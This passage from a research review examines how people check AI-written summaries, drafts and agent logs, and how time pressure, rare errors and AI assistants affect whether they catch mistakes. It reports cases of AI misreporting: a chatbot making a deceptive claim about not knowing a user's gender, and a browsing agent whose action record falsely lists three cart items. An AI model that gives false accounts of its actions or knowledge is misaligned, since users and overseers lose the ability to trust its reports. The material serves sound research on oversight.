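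The experiment also suggests what well-placed hedges could achieve. Steyvers and colleagues selected the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, with "I am not sure" attached to doubtful answers and "I am sure" to likely ones. In these cases, readers' confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Readers' own answers did not become more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not reveal the correct one.

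### Declining to answer

People may be less willing to say "I don't know" once an AI system gives them an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online texts seldom mention, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong. The three newer models they tried often got most of the questions right, but all failed on the hardest one.

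In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of questions without AI advice and 3% when they could ask for it. Across the experiments' unpaid conditions, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Advice must therefore have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right, as well as leading them to answer questions they would have declined. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the unpaid condition and from 37.7 to 73.5 in the paid one.

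In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer. Each cell in the table gives the result without this incentive, then the result with it.

| Experiment | Declined, no advice | Declined, with advice | Correct, no advice | Correct, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
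| Advice on request, payment rule shown each time | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, payment rule shown each time | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

The incentive made people with access to advice more accurate in all three experiments, partly because they asked for advice less often. In the second experiment, they requested it for an average of 4.53 of the six questions with the incentive and 5.27 without. When the payment rule appeared with every question, they also declined to answer somewhat more often, but still far less often than people without advice.

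In the third experiment, people with the incentive lost more money under the payment rule if they received advice. Those without advice answered 27% of the questions correctly and declined 39%, which works out at an average loss of about 4 cents over six questions. Those with advice answered 14% correctly and declined 7%, for a loss of about 39 cents. They would have done better by leaving every question blank. The sums were tiny, and larger stakes might have made people more careful.

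Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. The experiments don't establish this, because no participant saw a clumsy or hedged version of the advice. People may have assumed that an AI system would know. That would be a sensible assumption about a system that is usually right, but no one has yet tested whether people decline to respond as rarely with such a system.

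The questions also differ from summaries, which seldom have a single answer to copy. The closest parallel is a reader who would have said they couldn't judge whether a bridge is safe but, after reading a summary, feels able to approve crossing it. If a summary has that effect, the reader no longer sees a reason to ask for the source, and this does harm before the question of spotting errors arises.

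### Clear prose and learning

Summaries should still be easy to read. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much people remember from AI-written and human-written accounts of history. In the first experiment, 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919. Some read a text of about 500 words by ChatGPT, and others read one adapted from a blog post by specialists at the University of Washington. The ChatGPT group then answered more factual questions correctly.

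A second experiment, with about 1,900 people, compared ChatGPT's texts with Wikipedia articles and added a second event, the student protests of the Third World Liberation Front. Readers of the AI-written texts again remembered more, whether or not they knew an AI had written the text, and even when the researchers had given it a political slant. The benefit appeared across levels of education, income and digital literacy.

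Clearer prose may be only part of the reason. In the first experiment, Karell and colleagues had ChatGPT write the test questions from the blog post, then gave it those questions and their answers when asking for its own text. Both texts therefore contained the tested facts, but ChatGPT's version may have made them more prominent because the prompt identified them. Most people who request a summary don't supply a list of questions, though those who do might get a similar benefit.

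This evidence comes from summaries rather than separate answers, but it concerns memory for correct facts. The researchers designed the texts to avoid fabrications and did not test whether readers would notice any. A text that makes true details easy to remember could do the same for false ones, as when people remembered the wrong road sign after reading a summary of a video. But a reader who follows a text easily may have more attention left to notice that two of its statements conflict. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to plant the same errors in clear and clumsy versions of one summary and count how many readers of each version catch them.

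## Evidence on time pressure, workload and rare errors

No published experiment seems to have varied how much time people had to check an AI-written summary against its source. The closest experiments put people under time pressure while they weighed an AI system's recommendations or worked through documents with a chatbot.

### Recommendations against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle gave the alien's symptoms and rules for choosing a treatment. Participants could always work out the best medicine from what was on the screen, much as a reader can check a summary against a short source beside it. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but weaker one 20%, and a wrong one 20%.

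In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle, turned red at zero and kept counting into negative numbers, though there was no penalty for running over. The others saw no timer. Over-reliance means giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or weaker. Each cell in the table gives the result without the timer, then with it.

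| When the recommendation appeared | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After the person's own first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Scores with AI help barely fell, because most recommendations were good and following them saved time. But people also finished more puzzles. At these average speeds, someone who saw the recommendation with the puzzle would finish about 16 puzzles and accept roughly three poor recommendations without the timer, compared with about 29 puzzles and roughly seven poor recommendations with it.

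In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Over-reliance on recommendations shown with the puzzle was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference may have been small because people who had worked against the timer kept hurrying after it disappeared. Similarly, a reviewer who gets used to skimming in a busy week might keep skimming when the workload drops.

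In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants answered spatial and counting questions before seeing the AI's suggestion, and they followed it more often when they had longer to decide. This finding is compatible with the apparently opposite one from the alien puzzles if people in a hurry tend to keep whichever answer they had first. That was their own answer in this experiment, but often the AI's in the alien puzzles. Someone who reads a summary before the source, or instead of it, also starts from the AI's version.

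A pathology experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), found a smaller change. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, and their reliance on the AI's estimate rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5. The reliance measure includes agreement with both good and bad advice, so the rise is not necessarily over-reliance.

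### Differences between people

In the alien puzzles, people who over-relied on the AI more than most in the first ten minutes tended to do so again in the second ten. When Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups, the group that over-relied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, while the other group did not. Part of this difference comes from how the groups were formed, since rejecting bad recommendations raises scores. But the pattern mostly held when the researchers sorted people by their over-reliance in the first ten minutes and compared their scores in the second ten.

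Personality questionnaires predicted over-reliance only weakly, if at all. An employer would therefore have to test reviewers on items with known errors to find out which ones over-rely.

People who over-relied on recommendations seemed to do better when they had to answer before seeing one. On hard, timed puzzles, they scored 55% when the recommendation came first and 70% when they answered first. The equivalent for a summary would be to read the source and form a view before opening the summary, which would use up most of the time the summary was meant to save.

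### More time without more checking

Longer deadlines may not be enough if people start from the AI's output. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted water supply and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay recommending for or against a company's settlement offer. A chatbot with access to the documents was available to some people throughout, to others only in the first or last third of the time, and to the rest not at all.

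With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays, averaging 3.80 with early access and 3.49 with continuous access, compared with 2.75 without the chatbot. With 30 minutes, people who had begun by working alone tended to do better. The extra 20 minutes improved their essays a lot, but helped people who had started with the chatbot much less. People who had started with the chatbot also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. In a University of Chicago article about the experiment, Fu adds that they went back to the documents less once they began writing.

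The experiment suggests that a reviewer who starts with a summary and gets an extra 20 minutes may not spend them on the source. It does not measure missed errors, because the researchers had found no case of the chatbot misrepresenting a document in their tests.

Better tools don't automatically lead to more correction either. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle et al., 2026), 26 NASA researchers edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, with a suggested 20 minutes for each. The four source papers totaled at least 44 pages, far too much to read closely in that time. For one draft, participants had ordinary citations. For the other, an interface split the chatbot's answers into claims, matched them with claims in the papers, and listed relevant claims the answers had left out.

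This interface lowered average trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but participants' edited text stayed about as close to the original draft, with a similarity of 0.75 compared with 0.73. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the interface in limited time may have left people less attention for editing. They did not vary the time, so this explanation is untested.

### What a full check costs

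Checking summaries for errors can be slow. Clinical Trials Arena reports that in a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Mendel, a healthcare AI company, a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-written medical summary. GPT-4o and Llama 3 had each written summaries of about 500 words for 50 detailed medical notes. According to Mendel (2024), the underlying paper is *Faithfulness Hallucination Detection in Healthcare AI*, which the KDD data-mining conference accepted for its August 2024 meeting.

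Labelling is more work than deciding whether to approve a summary, because the clinician has to record and categorise every error. The clinicians also had many errors to record, as the counts in MedCity News' *How Often Do LLMs Hallucinate When Producing Medical Summaries?* (2024) add up to 769 across the 100 summaries, or nearly eight each. Mendel sells software that looks for such errors, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human checks are expensive. Even in these long checks, the human experts missed errors that the software found, according to Clinical Trials Arena.

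Other checks have been much quicker. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts each spent 30 hours on 100 summaries by doctors (18 minutes per summary) and 20 hours on 100 by language models (12 minutes per summary). The language-model summaries took less time because they covered only 20 patients. The experts agreed on only a little over half of the errors, so one person's 12-minute check would probably miss some. The physicians who prepared the verified summaries for Kambhamettu and colleagues spent 10 to 25 minutes on each.

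These times are plausible given how long it takes to check a single claim. At the pace of people given the full article in the experiment on threatened animals, checking a dozen statements would take about nine minutes. Irons and colleagues also found that these people reported a heavier workload than those given three paragraphs or an AI explanation.

A full check can easily take more time than the summary saves. In a ten-week hospital pilot described by epocrates, a medical reference service, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted patient summaries overnight. Five of the seven physicians cut their median documentation time, by at most 2.9 minutes, and the saving was not statistically significant. Even a 12-minute check would have taken about four times as long as the largest saving. The physicians valued the drafts mainly for the mental relief, which may depend on not having to check everything.

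### The cost of editing a draft

Reviewers who must correct errors as well as find them have more work to do. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth analysis of patient messages, estimated how much of an AI-drafted reply a clinician would change. Most of its 146,000 conversations were used for training, and the estimates come from three test sets totalling 700 messages.

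An automatic judge compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written, sentence by sentence. It measured precision (P), the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and recall (R), the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. The two combine into one score:

edit-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt listing the themes of good replies, had a precision of 20% and a recall of 43%. Turning its draft into the clinician's reply would mean deleting about four fifths of the draft and writing more than half of the reply. Its average edit-F1 was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

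A reply by another clinician scored only 0.24, so a low score does not necessarily mean a poor draft. Clinicians answer the same message in very different ways, and the measure counts every difference as an edit. A clinician might happily send a good reply that they would have worded differently. The score therefore comes closer to measuring how much a draft differs from the clinician's own reply than how much correction it needs.

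Some differences between the AI drafts and clinicians' replies mattered. Without special prompts or training, the smaller models included questions about symptoms in only 2% of drafts, while clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested changes to her diet, but the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

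According to Dartmouth's article, physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies, but the study did not measure how long either took. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians have to edit less than 30% of them. He also says that colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. If correcting a long draft takes more effort than starting again, a busy clinician has a reason to send it unedited. Many physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment sent flawed drafts unedited.

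A draft that needs less editing is not necessarily more accurate. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages and thought that those from two models run by the hospital would need less editing than drafts from Epic, a medical records company. The hospital models' advantage was largest in completeness and empathy, and the differences in correctness were smaller.

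### Rare errors

As models improve, reviewers meet fewer errors, and research on visual search suggests that they may miss a larger share of those that remain. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also affects trained radiologists, airport baggage screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

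Fewer errors get through when errors are rarer, even though reviewers miss a larger share of them. If summaries followed the same pattern, a reviewer of 1,000 summaries would miss 35 flawed ones when half were flawed, and three when 1% were. The number of flawed summaries would fall by a factor of 50, but the number missed would fall by a factor of only about 12. A company that measured its reviewers' detection rate on a test set full of errors would therefore overestimate the share they catch in ordinary use.

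People may miss rare targets for at least two reasons. One is that they may become more reluctant to say that they see a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) examines this shift of criterion across earlier experiments. The other is that their attention may drift. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

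Slowing people down may not solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forced slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that increased detection was mixing in bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. More recent work has planted extra "probe" targets. The equivalent for summaries would be planted errors, which somebody would have to remove before anyone relied on the text.

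Both causes could easily affect people who read summaries that are nearly always right. Unlike a baggage screener, a reader can also stop opening the source after finding nothing wrong the last fifty times. Screeners also know roughly what a weapon looks like, whereas an error in a summary can look like any other sentence. But readers have to follow the text for its content, which may hold their attention better than screening bags does.

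Researchers could test whether the effect applies to reading by giving several groups the same flawed summaries, mixed with enough correct ones that 50%, 10% or 1% of the summaries contain errors. It would apply if people caught fewer of the same errors when errors were rare. Recording false alarms and how often people opened the source would help to show why. The experiment would be expensive because, at 12 minutes per summary, a reader in the 1% group would encounter one error every 20 hours on average.

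### A reviewer's day

A reviewer who receives 40 summaries a day and has two hours for them can spend an average of three minutes on each. The table shows how many of the 40 the reviewer could check in full, using the times from the studies above.

| Minutes per full check | Checked in two hours | Share of the 40 | Hours to check all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 25% | 8 |
| 25 | 4 | 10% | 17 |
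| 92 | 1 | 2.5% | 61 |

Even with the quickest check, the reviewer leaves 30 of the 40 summaries unchecked. If the reviewer picks ten at random and finds every error in them, the overall detection rate is 25%. Spending three minutes on each of the 40 would catch more, as long as the reviewer can spot over a quarter of the flawed summaries in that time. The physicians who reviewed draft replies caught about a third of the flawed ones, but their sources were single messages, and more than one draft in five was flawed. With long sources and rare errors, the detection rate for three-minute checks could well fall below a quarter.

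The reviewer can improve on random choice by checking the summaries where an error would do the most harm. If ten of the 40 describe bridges that people will soon drive across, two hours is just enough to compare those ten with the engineers' notes.

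## Experiments that give reviewers an AI assistant

A reviewer who has three minutes for each summary might catch more errors if an AI assistant pointed them out. But the assistant can be wrong, so the reviewer has to judge its output as well as the summary. Researchers have tested several kinds of assistant, and some seem to have made people worse at catching errors.

### Critiques of summaries

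In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained a language model to write short summaries that answer questions about a text, and to criticise such summaries. One question was about the setting of a story about a quiet king. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention a video game, because the king is a character in Minecraft.

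Paid reviewers saw a summary and its source of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, and listed every flaw they could find. In half of the reviews they also saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt with a click, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the same model, from people doing the task honestly, or from people who had deliberately planted a hard-to-detect error.

With the critiques, reviewers listed about 50% more flaws. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. In the misleading summaries, they found the planted error 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them, so they still missed more than half of the planted errors with help.

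Reviewers might have adopted the assistant's critiques without checking them. To test this, the researchers asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge whether each listed flaw was real. They accepted 71% of the flaws listed with assistance and 73% of those listed without it. Reviewers listed more flaws with assistance, however, and the published figures imply that real flaws rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and false ones from about 0.2 to 0.4. Someone who sends back every summary with a listed flaw would therefore catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

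Complaints about coverage, meaning omissions, increased the most, although most of the additional flaws were minor. A critique may be especially useful for catching omissions because it identifies the missing content, which the reader can then look for in the source.

A lack of critiques is weaker evidence that a summary is sound. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models detected flawed summaries with how well the models explained the flaws. The models correctly rated some summaries as flawed but did not identify the problem in their critiques, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

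OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) presented the experiment as promising for human supervision of AI on difficult tasks. Such supervision requires people to reach the right verdict, which is harder than listing more flaws.

### Candidate answers and subtasks

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger study of verdicts. In it, 416 online workers answered 3,957 questions, such as whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

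In one kind of assistance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed up to three answers to a question, each with a short rationale, and the person chose one. The researchers showed the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence so that people would not simply choose the one the model rated most likely to be correct.

The other kind, iterative subtask delegation, split the question into smaller ones. Gemini 3 Flash answered each subtask several times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which the person could edit, and left the other subtasks to the person. The model then either split unresolved subtasks further or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

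The table shows the percentage of questions that the groups answered correctly.

| | Unassisted | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans for a robot | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because people also did better on the questions the model got right, by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 with subtasks. Each model answered nearly two thirds of the questions correctly, so these gains roughly offset or exceeded the losses. A company that measured only average accuracy would not notice that its reviewers were correcting far fewer of the model's errors.

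The figures imply that groups approved about 10 of every 100 unsafe plans without assistance, 19 with candidate answers and 15 with subtasks. The assisted groups also judged more of the safe plans correctly. Assistance may therefore have made people more reluctant to flag plans in general, whether or not it also changed their ability to tell safe plans from unsafe ones.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the differences. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. People in different conditions may have differed in skill or practice. For the robot tasks, only 11 people provided the unassisted judgements, compared with 21 for candidate answers and 43 for subtasks. With three judgements on each of 640 tasks, the 11 unassisted people averaged about 175 judgements each,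 while people in the subtask condition averaged about 45.

The researchers also identified the models' errors by having them answer the questions alone. The advice a person saw sometimes differed from those answers, partly because the models could search the web for some questions when working alone but not when assisting people.

### How the assistance misled people

More detailed results make over-reliance a plausible explanation for the losses. In some cases the model's favourite candidate was wrong but the correct answer was also on the screen. In those cases, people who picked one of the candidates chose the correct one only 11% of the time on questions about deception, and 16% of the time when choosing the better of two chatbot replies. These questions had two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time. People couldn't see which candidate the model favoured,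 but its rationales may have made that candidate more convincing.

In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot told a user that people of their demographic were less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed the user was male. It then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted people recognised the deception. Sonnet's rationale for the wrong verdict was that the chatbot had truthfully stated what it did not know. Its rationale for the right verdict was more tentative. Two of the three people who saw both rationales chose the wrong verdict.

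Subtasks can guide people to a wrong conclusion in a similar way. The model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks for questions about cultural knowledge, where a person might have expected to do part of the work. When the answers all support the same conclusion, reading them can feel like careful checking, although the reader is only following the model's reasoning.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), had a less worrying result. It tested assistance on questions about which GPT-5-mini was least confident. Seeing the model's two likeliest answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where the model was wrong, although the smaller gain could be due to chance. The assistance did little to help people correct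 the model, but it didn't make them worse at it, perhaps because they seldom answered these hard questions correctly by themselves.

Splitting up questions helped with some tasks in that study, such as answering questions about long texts, but did not improve deception detection. When a suspicious conversation was about gardening, for example, the model produced subtasks about gardening advice and none about whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously. A reviewer who worked through the list would not be reminded of the question that mattered, because the assistant had omitted it.

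People's independent judgements are valuable even when they are no more accurate than the model's. In Shi and colleagues' study, the unassisted groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried many ways of choosing between the groups' answers and Sonnet's, mostly based on confidence, but on average these did slightly worse than taking every answer from the more accurate of the two. Still, a reviewer who disagrees with an AI system has a good reason to check the source text, even if nobody can yet tell which of them is right.

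### Arguments on both sides

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that a model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first of two studies, 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers and could discuss them with GPT-4, which got 75% of the questions right. Half of the people first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not more accurate overall. Because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, a modest loss of accuracy on the rest could cancel out the gain.

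In the second study, people read long answers by GPT-4 and then researched them online. Some also received GPT-4's guidance on how to investigate its claims. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, search results made false answers less believable. One possible reason is confirmation bias. Someone who expects the model to be right may search for supporting evidence and find enough to feel reassured.

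Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more optimistic experiment from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people with a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. In the reanalysis, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model on factual questions were less likely to answer correctly, though longer conversations may have occurred on harder questions. Recchia and colleagues also point out that people could have succeeded without examining the model's reasoning, by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy works only if people know things that the model doesn't.

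The strongest evidence for showing both sides comes from Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. They had 450 people in Germany report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose which legal provision each post broke. They randomly assigned 150 to work without AI, 150 to see a single AI recommendation with a reason, and 150 to see AI arguments for and against several provisions, a design they call evaluative AI. Each person with AI assistance reported one post for which the AI was right and one for which the researchers had planted an error.

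| | Single recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct choice when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median decision time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose correctly 28 percentage points more often. The benefit was largest for plausible errors, such as recommending a provision on incitement instead of one on hate speech. People could more easily reject a completely irrelevant provision, even when the AI recommended it.

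The 4.7-point difference when the AI was right could be due to chance. If it is real, and if both differences stayed the same as errors became rarer, arguments on both sides would lead to more correct choices whenever the AI was wrong more than about 14% of the time. Below that error rate, the single recommendation would lead to more correct choices overall, although people would still accept more of the AI's errors.

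These results come from comparing two kinds of assistance, so the 28 points are not a gain over working without AI. The designs differed in highlighting as well as in their arguments. The single recommendation came with a provision already highlighted, which may have made people less likely to consider others. The other design highlighted nothing, and people using it often chose correctly even though the planted error came with stronger supporting arguments than its competitors.

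Although choices had improved, two trained assessors found no reliable differences between the three groups in the reasons people wrote for their reports. When the AI suggested an overly broad provision, 91.7% of people given arguments on both sides and 81.5% of those given a single recommendation asked for a severe measure such as removing the post. That difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that considering both sides made people more restrained.

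### Quotations from court files

Citing the source can help people check a recommendation, much as links helped readers of medical notes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on debt cases in Los Angeles. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond, but it must first check that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case, and the average file is about 55 pages long. In an audit of 188 cases where the court had granted a default judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

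The researchers built an assistant that extracts quotations and tables relevant to a requirement, then searches for them in the original files and discards any it can't find. GPT-4.1 then uses the remaining evidence to write a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation. The reader can click through to the page with the quotation highlighted. Searching the original files prevents invented quotations, but the model may still miss relevant evidence or misinterpret it.

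Sixty-six law students, randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, each reviewed 12 cases after 80 minutes of training. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. Accuracy improved most on facts that take a lot of searching to verify. For example, it rose from 78% to 88% on the date of the last payment and from 86% to 95% on the balance of the debt.

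Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes. They relied on it too much in a few cases, accepting wrong recommendations on requirements that unassisted students had judged correctly. But they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, so they evidently did more than copy it, though the differences might be due to chance.

The students also seem to have become better at telling defective cases from sound ones. For defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, the detection rate rose from 73% to 82%, and the false-alarm rate fell from 18% to 9%. However, only 11 of the reviewed cases had such defects, so the higher detection rate reflects just one more case detected.

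Each student had up to ten minutes per case, more than twice as long as a court attorney gets. People with only four minutes might gain more from having the assistant find the evidence, or they might stop opening the files and accept whatever it recommends.

### Experts who notice errors but keep their ratings

Reviewers need to catch the assistant's errors as well as those in the AI output they are reviewing. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), an AI judge scored teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos by themselves. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own ratings. They were warned that the judge could be wrong and told to verify its scores.

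The researchers had changed some of the judge's scores by at least two points, which produced 26 usable planted errors. Experts caught 44% of these, where any disagreement with the score counted as a catch, and had a false-alarm rate of 10%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1, close to that of Reviewer A in the opening example. The detection rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for scores that were off by two points to 41% for three points and 55% for four. Experts caught 51% of the scores that were too favourable and 40% of those that were too harsh.

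The experts seldom changed their own ratings. They revised 21% of them when the judge's score was a planted error and 17% when it was about right. Keeping a rating was often the right response to a planted error, since the expert had already formed an independent view. Only 17% of the revisions in planted-error cases moved towards the planted score and away from the researchers' reference score. Having experts rate the videos first may have limited the damage from errors they did not notice, but their reluctance to revise also reduced the benefit of good advice.

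The advice was sometimes very good. The judge pointed out that the narrator of a video about cell division had placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. None of the 12 experts had objected to this in their own ratings, and one had commented that they didn't know enough to assess it.

On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the judge's output. The AI may not account for all of this improvement, because no group rated the videos a second time without it. The person who set the reference scores had also seen the AI's comments. The improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against references based only on the experts' initial ratings.

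### Features of the designs that help

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which designs help people catch errors, because it depends heavily on how accurate the AI is. The court assistant by itself was more accurate than unassisted students on all seven requirements, so students would have improved even by accepting every recommendation. To learn whether people catch more errors, researchers have to look separately at cases where the AI is wrong.

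Hiding the model's verdict does not seem to be enough to help people catch its errors. Shi and colleagues hid which candidate answer Sonnet favoured, but people corrected fewer of its errors. Students caught most of the court assistant's mistakes even though it gave a definite recommendation on every requirement.

The more successful designs gave people something specific to check or a reason to doubt the answer. Reviewers can look in the source for a flaw described in a critique, and a quotation from a court file shows them where a date or an amount came from. Arguments against a legal provision give the reader a reason to reject it. In the less successful designs, candidate answers came only with reasons to accept them, and the subtasks often came with answers already filled in.

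This explanation does not account for GPT-4's arguments for both answers, which also supported each answer without criticising it but helped people when the model was wrong. The difference may be that GPT-4 made a case for each side, while Sonnet could give a persuasive rationale for its top answer and a weak one for the alternative. The studies also used different models, tasks and readers, any of which could explain the different results.

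Researchers could test the explanation by giving people the same flawed summaries with a verdict, with evidence, or with both. Shi and colleagues describe a similar fact-checking experiment by Rishub Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. Redesigned action records for AI agents could also distinguish evidence from verdicts.

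An assistant reviewing the farm bridge summary could report that the load limit of 8 tonnes is plausible for a bridge with a sound deck, which would probably make a reader more willing to accept the error. It could instead quote the engineer's sentence about 3 tonnes beside the summary's figure and add that the engineer also mentioned two loose bolts. The reader could then confirm both problems in a few seconds by opening the engineer's note.

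## Experiments on reviewing AI agents' plans and action records

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to use a web-browsing AI agent to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart. One participant also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the agent's action record, a log of its steps, reasons and screenshots, that three items were in the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

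The source here is the cart, and the third item in the record is a fabrication. Reading more of the agent's text would probably not have exposed it, because the participant wanted three items and the record matched the plan to add three. The participant needed to open the cart and count the items. A request to approve the payment would have helped only if it had prompted that check.

### What an agent shows and when the user approves

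Before it starts, an agent of this kind writes a plan listing the steps to take. While it works, it adds each step to the action record, often with a short reason and a screenshot. When it finishes, it gives a final answer, usually with a summary of how it reached that answer.

A reader can check an agent's action record and final answer against what the agent changed or consulted, such as a shopping cart, a file or a web page. A plan describes things that have not happened yet, so the reader can check it only against the request, the documents the agent will use, and their own idea of how to do the task.

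Users review agents' work at different points, depending on the product. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used Magentic-UI, a research interface from Microsoft. Its users can edit the plan before the agent starts and take over the browser while it runs. They must approve any action the agent can't undo, and at the end they decide whether to accept the answer. Other agents finish the work before users review it. Developers seem to review coding agents' work mostly this way, according to research cited in *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

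### Editing a plan before execution

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people get better results when they can change an agent's plan. In a simulation, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, booking flights and setting an alarm. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date.

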